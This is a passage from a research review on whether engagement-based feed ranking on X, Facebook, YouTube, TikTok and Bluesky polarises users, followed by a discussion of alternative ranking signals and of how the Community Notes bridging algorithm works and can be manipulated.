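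Bier's account is the closest thing to a public test of one signal in X's formula. If it is accurate, reply prediction was responsible for most of the provocation in people's feeds. But Bier gave no data and didn't say how X measured "ragebait". The change also reduced the relative influence of replies to strangers and filled feeds with posts from friends at the same time. It doesn't directly address the study's main finding, which concerned posts from accounts that people already followed.

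There is also evidence that ranking can promote hostile posts to users who never reply. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, just after polls opened in the US presidential election, to 28 November. GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personas, with ages, home towns and political views based on national surveys. Every account spent four sessions a day in the ranked feed and four in the chronological one. It could like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore the post, but it could not reply.

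The ranked feed still contained a larger share of toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. X amplified right-leaning posts to both left- and right-leaning personas. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning personas fewer of them than the chronological feed did. An account's own angry replies can't have caused any of this, but other people's might have, because X learns from all its users which posts provoke replies. The software agents may also have engaged with different posts than the voters they imitated would have, and the researchers had told them to like, follow or open something at least once every five posts.

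### Why YouTube audits disagree

Later studies mostly failed to confirm warnings from journalists and some early researchers that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extremism. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an analysis of about 800 political channels in which recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones. It also describes a German audit in which happier videos increasingly replaced sad and negative ones as the researchers followed the recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) attributes the mixed evidence largely to differences in method.

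Some studies of recommendations use automated accounts that click whatever comes next. These show where recommendations lead, but hardly anyone watches that way. Other studies use records of real viewing, which don't show what people would have watched without recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses simulations to argue that both kinds of study can be right. Blindly following recommendations can lead to niche, extreme material, but people with ordinary tastes turn it down when they see it, so it attracts little real viewing.

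Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom had watched far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from the history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top suggestion beside the video, one chose at random from the suggestions beside the video, and one chose at random from the home page.

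On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the home page.

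YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, before these people's histories began, so the study doesn't show that the early warnings were wrong at the time. The baseline also reflects YouTube's influence, because the real viewers saw recommendations and presumably clicked on some.

These results don't contradict the audits of Twitter and X, because the baselines are very different. Almost any broad recommender will look moderate beside what a committed partisan chooses to read. Milli and colleagues compared ranking with the newest posts from accounts people followed, which is a much less partisan baseline. A platform's ranking could add hostility to most people's feeds and still be milder than what its most extreme users would choose for themselves.

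### Changing results on TikTok

TikTok audits usually compare accounts with different interests or follow one account over time, so they show how recommendations drift but don't measure the difference from a chronological feed. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) reports 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers first showed each account videos that favoured one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Across about 394,000 videos, the recommendations leaned Republican in all three states, mainly because of videos attacking the other party. The imbalance remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views, comments and shares, so popularity alone doesn't explain it.

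A newer audit found the opposite lean. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, each with an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and used cooking videos as a neutral comparison. A language model chose videos that matched each account's interest and opinions, and the account watched them to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. TikTok tended to move accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos. It strongly reinforced the interest in US politics, and its recommendations drifted towards videos opposed to the political right.

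Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the drift. Donald Trump was president by then, and a feed that rewards attacks may favour whichever side has more to attack. This would fit both audits, because the Republican lean in 2024 came mostly from attacks on Democrats, who then held the presidency. But the studies used different methods, and the newer one had only eight accounts for each combination of topic and opinion, so the reversal may not come from TikTok.

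Totals are especially unreliable on a platform where a few videos get most of the views. *Auditing Differential Visibility* cites a study of TikTok videos about Israel and Gaza in which pro-Palestinian videos averaged nearly five times as many views as pro-Israeli ones, although the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer views than the median pro-Israeli one.

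## Whether engagement ranking polarises users

A feed can be angrier without making its readers more divided. Whether experiments find that engagement ranking polarises users depends on which of three things they measure: exposure, policy opinions or affective polarisation. Exposure is what people see. Policy opinions are views on matters such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Policy opinions and affective polarisation can change independently. For example, someone can move to the right on immigration without liking the left any less.

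Changing a feed reliably changes exposure. Effects on opinions and feelings are smaller, and researchers have found them in only some trials.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff ran experiments on consenting users. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from George Washington University's IDDP, reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Attitudes also did not change in a related experiment that reduced reshared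 posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess. The second result is striking because Facebook's own researchers had found that misinformation and toxicity were unusually common in reshared posts.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people become more extreme because feeds mostly show them their own side. The median American user got about half of all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15 per cent from opposing ones. For some of the 23,377 people in the sample, the researchers lowered the rank of all posts from like-minded sources, political or not.

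| Share of posts seen | Normal feed | Feed with like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of them. They also looked for groups that had reacted differently, such as people with stronger views or weaker digital skills, and found none.

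This is a precise null result, but the treatment barely reduced exposure to the posts that seem most likely to polarise people. The average participant saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day but only about one fewer uncivil post. The treatment may also have had effects that cancelled out. It increased posts from opposing sources on Facebook by about a third, and *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a research review, cites a Twitter experiment in which people became more polarised after seeing posts by the other party's opinion leaders.

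Both groups in this experiment also kept Facebook's engagement ranking. The result is evidence against the echo-chamber theory, but it provides little evidence on whether the weights on comments and shares polarise users.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While the chronological experiment was running, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These measures changed the normal feed, which the control group was using, and so altered the baseline. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) complain in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and his co-authors did not report this.

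In the original paper, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If that fall had applied to the whole experiment and to the same content, the share in the ranked feed would normally have been about 22 per cent lower than in the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the periods did not match exactly, and because one team judged outlets by their ratings while the other judged users by how often they had been reported for misinformation.

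The dispute is mainly about exposure. The null result on attitudes would be weaker if the emergency measures had also removed polarising material. Bagchi and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it, and the public doesn't know when most of the measures began or what each one did. The criticism applies less to the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups used the ranked feed throughout.

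### Switching X's ranking on and off

Meta's chronological feed experiment removed ranking for people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues could also test the reverse on X, because the platform let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This let them measure the effect of switching ranking on among the 1,206 users who had previously used the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the other 3,759.

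| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Index of opinions on policy and current news (positive = more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched ranking on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president.

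The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to be sure. If this is right, ranking pushed the parties' policy opinions further apart without making their supporters dislike each other more, so a study that measured only affective polarisation would have missed the effect.

The direction of the shift probably depends on the platform. X's ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones at the time, and a feed that promoted both equally might move people in both directions or not at all.

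### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference between the two experiments. A ranked feed shows people posts by strangers, and some users follow those strangers. If these users later go back to a chronological feed, they still see posts from the accounts they followed.

The data fit this explanation. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched ranking on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not. If both groups had then seen their feeds in chronological order, conservative accounts' share of posts would have been 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched ranking on. People who switched ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

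This could explain Meta's null result too. Most people in that trial had presumably used a ranked feed for years. Their chronological feed still showed posts from the friends and pages they had added in that time, so it might not have differed enough to change their minds. Quitting a platform removes both the ranking and those accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised.

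But newly followed accounts probably explain only part of the shift on X. Switching ranking on led fewer than 4 people in 100 to start following conservative accounts. If they alone had moved the group's average by 0.12 SD, they would have had to move by more than 3 SD on average, which is implausible. Others who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more, but the posts in the ranked feed probably influenced some people who followed nobody new. A simpler explanation for the asymmetry could then be that people don't drop an opinion within seven weeks just because they stop seeing the posts that led them to it.

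The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences. However, the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Randomly giving new users one feed or the other from their first day would be a cleaner test.

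### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

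After three days without any changes, the researchers ran two experiments for a week, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which increased exposure by 23 per cent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

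| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues convey the size of these shifts by comparing them with about three years of the recent rise in American affective polarisation. The comparison does not estimate how much feeds contributed to that rise. They measured the lasting effect only one day after the trial, so it may have faded soon afterwards. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

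The estimates are almost equal in size although the doses were very different. Either adding hostile posts has much more influence than removing them, or the similarity is partly due to chance, which is quite plausible given the wide intervals.

It is also unclear whether the change would reduce engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant difference in visits, likes, reposts or time spent. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news article on the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

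Piccardi and his co-authors show that hostile posts can affect how people feel about the other party. Engagement ranking would polarise users this way only if it added enough of these posts to matter. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that ranking increased hostility in Twitter feeds, and that the tweets it selected made readers feel worse about the other side immediately afterwards. Yet when Gauthier and colleagues switched ranking on for seven weeks, affective polarisation did not change.

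The results may conflict for several reasons. The extension inserted posts chosen for their hostility, while switching on X's ranking also brings in a lot of entertainment. Piccardi's team recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, and tested them during a presidential campaign. X may also have changed between 2023 and 2024. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" and that findings about Twitter from four years ago may not apply to X.

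### Believing that others are more hostile

Ranking may also change how hostile people think others are. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or one that reduced the influence of extreme users.

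Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that, before the election, the engagement-ranked feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. Users of the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

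This fits the suggestion in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* that digital media may increase perceived polarisation more than actual polarisation. Mistakenly believing that the other side is full of hatred could still do harm, for example by making people less willing to compromise. Bluesky's users lean left, so people on a more politically mixed platform might react differently.

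The strength of this experiment is that the researchers wrote the ranking themselves, so they knew what it did and that nobody would change it halfway through. Neither the X studies nor the chronological trial on Facebook could guarantee this.

### Personalised rankings that reward engagement

Real platforms combine personalisation with rewards for active engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied this combination on an artificial news site with hundreds of paid participants. Each person saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, which stood in for liking or sharing. Their choices changed the ranking that later participants saw.

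Within one political group, an article's popularity is:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

Here η (eta) is the extra reward for a highlight. A second setting, λ (lambda), controls personalisation. At λ = 0, everyone's actions count equally and all groups see the same list. At λ = 1, each group's list (left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning) is ranked using only the actions of readers in that group.

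The model assumes that people with extreme views highlight more often than moderates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that right-leaning readers respond to two articles like this:

| Article | Clicks | Highlights | Popularity, η = 0 | Popularity, η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately right-wing | 60 | 3 | 60 | 360 |
| Extremely right-wing | 40 | 8 | 40 | 840 |

The reward moves the extreme article past the moderate one into first place, although fewer people chose it. Readers tend to click on whatever is near the top, so moderate right-wing readers then choose the extreme article more often and raise its popularity further. With full personalisation, the same thing happens separately on the left, and the two audiences become more polarised.

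The live experiment compared a list with neither feature to a list with strong versions of both. The combination led people to more extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right read. Because the experiment changed both features together, it can't show how much each contributed. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulations. A reward of 100 is also steeper than Facebook's in 2018, when a significant comment earned 30 times as many points as a like.

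"Polarisation" in this study means a difference in what people click on, which can arise from the order of the list without anyone's opinions changing. A controlled experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues examined beliefs. A University of Copenhagen news release on that experiment, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, reports that alternatives to engagement ranking can have these effects. But participants formed these beliefs during the experiment, so they are presumably easier to influence than party loyalty.

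### Division without engagement ranking

Surveys support Facebook's defence that partisan division is older than the company and has not grown everywhere the site is popular. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared affective polarisation in 12 rich countries over about four decades. It rose fastest in the United States but fell in several others, including Germany and Sweden. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* likewise objects to blaming algorithms for Americans' inability to agree on basic facts.

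The long trend shows that feeds did not start the division, and the comparison between countries suggests that they are not enough to cause it. Feeds could still make it worse in a country that is already dividing.

Another objection is that the effects are small even when researchers find them. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts from someone's feed produced a change of only two degrees out of 100, and a six-month trial of alternative rankings, covered in the next section, had a very small average effect on affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues note that politics and news are only a small part of what people see on Facebook, and that people also get information from many other places. Small average effects can still matter across hundreds of millions of users, especially in close elections. Researchers don't know whether the effects build up over years or level off after a week,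 and this matters far more than their exact short-term size.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, go further and argue that the basic structure of social media may produce division however feeds are ranked. They simulated a platform with 500 users. A language model played each user according to a profile from a US election survey. At each step, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. After 10,000 steps, about 92 per cent of follows were between users on the same political side, and a tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan also tended to have slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged 0.11 across the five runs and was almost zero in one of them.

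Larooij and Törnberg say that these problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization", but their main simulation used a simple form of engagement ranking to fill half of each user's feed. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from followed accounts and five widely reposted posts by strangers.

The better evidence for their argument comes from a version that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users still mostly followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. So users separated into political camps even without engagement ranking, although much of the inequality in attention depended on it.

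The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone came to dislike the other side. Its results also depend on whether the language model follows and reposts as people do. For instance, the model may exaggerate how often Democrats follow Democrats because it has learned the stereotype.

Some evidence suggests that such simulations can be useful. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 AI agents received extra posts from verified news sources. Their engagement with news changed in the same direction as people's did in a comparable human study, and by a similar amount. But predicting whether people will click on more news is easier than predicting how a network of friends and enemies will grow over thousands of steps.

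### What people post in response

Even a perfect trial on individual users would miss some effects of ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the messages available to everyone. Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies online media, made a similar argument about the Meta experiments. He thinks the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect.

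Suppose 10 per cent of posts would be hostile on a platform that had never used engagement ranking. After some years of ranking, people have learned to write more hostile posts, and the figure is 15 per cent. Ranking then raises hostile posts to 18 per cent of what users see. A trial that gives some users a chronological feed compares 18 per cent with 15 and finds a difference of 3 points. The full effect is 8 points, but the trial can't detect the other 5 because both groups read posts by the same people.

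The Bluesky experiment doesn't rule this out, although its participants did not change what they posted. The researchers altered the feeds they read, but not how Bluesky showed their posts to others. An angry post reached roughly the same audience as before, so participants had no new reason to write one.

Clementson's argument explains how short trials could find no effect even if engagement ranking does serious harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm occurred. Polish and Spanish parties complained about Facebook's 2018 ranking, which fits the argument, but the evidence on what parties actually posted is weaker.

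Each research design therefore leaves a different question open:

| Design | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Switching ranking off | Effects that disappear within weeks | Lasting effects of earlier ranking, including on whom people follow |
| Switching ranking on | The combined effect of everything ranking changes | Which part of the ranking caused it |
| Demoting like-minded sources | The effect of seeing less of one's own side | The effect of seeing more of it |
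| Moving hostile posts | The effect of one kind of content | How much of that content engagement ranking adds |
| Artificial news site | How clicks and rankings reinforce each other | Lasting changes in attitudes |
| Simulated platform | What would follow if people behaved as the model assumes | Whether they do |

A platform could measure how ranking affects what authors write by changing how it ranks posts from a random group of authors and checking whether they start to write differently. This would miss the effect of authors copying one another, as the students in the search experiment did. A trial that changed the ranking for whole countries or language communities could capture that effect, but it would have to run for months and include enough communities to separate the effect of ranking from that of local politics.

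## Ranking by something other than engagement

If ranking changes what people post, ranking by something other than predicted engagement will change it too. Every alternative therefore needs the same test as engagement, which is whether someone could raise the measure without making a better post.

Platforms already use signals other than engagement in their rankings. Much of what is publicly known about the results is in a 2024 workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which draws on leaked documents and participants' experience, so most of the company figures below are several years old.

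### Caps and negative feedback

The smallest change is to keep ranking by predicted engagement but limit how much any one kind of engagement can add to a post's score. In the worked example from the first section, the contentious post scored 0.43, of which 0.405 came from replies, and the photograph scored 0.1375. If the platform capped the points from replies at 0.1, the contentious post would fall to 0.125 and rank below the photograph.

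A cap needs no new data, but it treats all replies alike. A post asking the neighbours about a lost dog would hit the same limit as an insult. An author who has reached the cap on replies can still raise the score through shares or watch time. Caps reduce the reward for gaming the ranking, but they don't make any signal a better guide to value.

Negative feedback adds some information, but not much. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It still got useful results from a model that predicted dislike, using signals such as taps on the X in the corner of a post. In surveys, users rated posts 3.3 per cent higher than a control group did for being worth their time, and 4.3 per cent higher for leading to useful political discussion. "Viral inflammatory content" became 8 to 10 per cent less common.

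But people also use these buttons against each other. A 2019 study of Twitter found users reporting posts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms cap the effect of reports, and some have explored giving each user a trust score, so that a group can't bury a post just by reporting it together. Facebook also found that it could identify low-quality content from negative reactions by a diverse range of people, which a single faction would find harder to produce.

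### Surveys and predicted satisfaction

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. A platform can predict how users who weren't surveyed would answer and add those predictions to the ranking score, as YouTube does with viewers' ratings of videos. One of YouTube's surveys had four favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable option, to counter people's habit of giving fours and fives.

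In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms told the workshop that predictions for at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention. Predictions for other surveys did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence about the relationship.

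Surveys are harder to manipulate than likes because the platform chooses who answers, usually at random. A campaign with a thousand accounts can like the same post a thousand times, but it can't make the platform survey all of those accounts about it.

Predicted survey answers are less protected from manipulation, because the models that produce them rely partly on engagement. If long comments usually accompany favorable survey answers, a post that provokes long, angry comments might get a high prediction even though its readers would have rated it badly. The platform could correct the model with new surveys, but the post may have finished spreading by then.

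People may also sincerely ask for divisive posts. When Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by stated preference, most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Asking someone about one post also can't show how months of such posts affect them. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, in which Facebook adjusts volunteers' feeds to their direct feedback over several months.

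### Quality ratings

A quality score applies to a post or its source and is the same for every viewer. Google pays raters to judge search results against written guidelines. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has also used professional raters, along with signs of a website's standing outside Facebook, such as how much search traffic it gets.

The tests at Facebook and YouTube described earlier suggest that ranking by quality lowers engagement at first and raises it later, so lost business may matter less than two other problems. Somebody has to decide what counts as quality for people who never agreed to the definition, and a score based on a site's standing favours established publishers over good new ones.

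How easily people can game a quality score depends on what goes into it. If software scores posts on their wording, people can raise their scores by learning which wording does well, and language models have made that easy. Search traffic is harder to fake because it depends on what people do outside the platform.

Even an accurate score won't help much if other signals outweigh it. The Integrity Institute, whose members have worked on trust and safety at technology companies, checked the lists of most-viewed posts and links that Facebook published for 2021 and 2022. Between 60 and 80 per cent failed a basic test, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied the material. Facebook was using several quality measures by then, but evidently not in a way that kept such posts off the lists.

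### Why adding more objectives isn't enough

Platforms usually add survey and quality predictions to the formula as extra weighted terms, which still leaves one sum and one target. Here are two posts with invented scores out of 100, and a feed that gives the three measures equal weight:

| Measure | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | 80 | 45 |
| Predicted survey answer | 35 | 45 |
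| Quality | 30 | 50 |
| **Sum** | **145** | **140** |
| **At least 40 on every measure?** | **No** | **Yes** |

Post C ranks first although it is worse on two of the three measures. If the platform doubles the weight on quality, D leads 190 to 175. But C's author could regain the lead without improving the post's quality. Raising its predicted engagement from 80 to 96 would be enough, and a ruder headline might achieve that.

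With a minimum of 40 on every measure, extra engagement doesn't help C. Its author has to raise the survey prediction by 5 points and quality by 10. The author could still try to fake both, but that would take more effort than exaggerating engagement, which was already strong.

Measurement errors do more harm with minimum standards than in a sum, where high scores can offset one that is wrongly low. If a post must meet every standard, any one error can exclude a good post. If a good post has a 90 per cent chance of passing each standard, and the errors are independent, it has a 73 per cent chance of passing three standards and a 43 per cent chance of passing eight. Survey predictions that correlate at only about 0.2 with real answers would be a poor basis for a strict cut-off.

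Authors also have no reason to exceed a standard, as in the model by Chen and colleagues. The platform still has to rank the posts that pass. If it ranks them by predicted engagement, the old incentives return among those posts, though within limits.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree. The best-documented example is Community Notes, which Twitter started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system picks which notes to show everyone and doesn't rank the feed, but its method shows how a platform can measure this kind of agreement.

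Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that X still uses as the core of the system. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts each one as:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ (mu) is how favourably people rate notes in general, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. If both have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness, iₙ, accounts for approval that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain.

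The software uses a table of who rated which notes and how, without labels for who is on the left or right, and looks for the values that best reproduce those ratings. People who keep agreeing with each other end up with similar viewpoint values. The software also penalises large values, and the penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint whenever it can. A note can appear publicly only if iₙ reaches 0.40.

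Once the software has estimated each rater's viewpoint, scoring a note is like fitting a straight line to dots on a chart. Each dot is a rater, with viewpoint along the bottom and rating up the side. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height in the middle of the chart, minus the usual level of ratings, is the note's helpfulness.

Suppose all raters sit at either −1 or +1, and the usual level is 0.2. Two notes have a hundred ratings each:

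| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings at −1 | 90 of 90 | 35 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings at +1 | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| "Helpful" overall | 90% | 70% |
| Height of the line in the middle | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Helpfulness before penalties | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

Note 1 is more popular, but its line falls steeply from 1 to 0, while Note 2's line is flat at 0.7. Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful", would have reversed the result.

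Wojcik's team at Twitter surveyed people to compare the old rule for choosing notes with the bridging method. People who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, and those who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 per cent less likely. Republicans in particular found the bridging method's notes more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. A later, larger survey put the effect of the bridging method at 26 per cent. The drop isn't surprising, because the team had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result of several is usually partly luck. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw the notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the tweets.

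### Posing as both sides

Fake approval from one side has little effect under this method. If a thousand more accounts at −1 call note 1 helpful, the line still runs from 1 to 0, with a height of 0.5 in the middle. An engagement formula would count them as a thousand more interested people.

An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaming Consensus* that an attacker can create them, because the model estimates an account's viewpoint entirely from its past ratings. One person can have their accounts rate other notes in ways that place some on each side. When all the accounts then approve the same note, the model counts this as agreement across the divide.

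The researchers, who included members of X's Community Notes team, tested the idea on real data outside the live system. Up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" could have done so. These figures are for the core model alone, without X's other safeguards.

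Some obvious defences don't help much. X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, which the posing accounts are set up to supply. Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's description of its own version, says a contributor must submit 10 ratings before any of them count. That slows an attacker down, but the attack already involves building up a rating history.

X's newer defence is to ask a random sample of contributors about each note. If the sample's score differs too much from the overall score, the note doesn't appear. As in a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask, so an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into a 1 per cent sample. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes.

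Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one, since a note needs support from both sides and can fail if either withholds it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, every note the system published was unhelpful. These raters didn't have to coordinate. Real saboteurs may behave less consistently than simulated ones, and would also have to get past safeguards such as the random samples.

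### What the wait for agreement costs

Most notes are never published. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9 per cent of its notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most misleading posts have already passed their peak. Meta publishes about 6 per cent. Many of the rest deserve to stay hidden, but in simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm consistently left more than 40 per cent of the helpful ones unpublished, even when every rater was honest. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3 per cent. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from too few ratings and from who chooses to rate which notes.

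The penalty on iₙ makes the shortage worse. By Laprevotte's calculation, it works as if every note started with about nine neutral ratings:

published score = average support × k / (k + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and average support is what remains after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. Note 2 has average support of 0.5. With a hundred ratings, it scores 0.46 and appears, but with ten equally favourable ratings it would score 0.26 and not yet appear. This protects readers from notes that only a few friends have approved. But among the notes that failed only on this score, a third already had enough average support and just needed more ratings. Many of them will never get enough, because raters move on within a day or two.

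Laprevotte's proposed replacement uses separate standards. It describes each note by eight measures, four for each side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number from people with strong views. A new note must do at least as well on all eight as several notes that X has already published. It must also pass further checks, including whether it would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. Overwhelming support from one side can't make up for weak support from the other, unless X has accepted a similar imbalance before.

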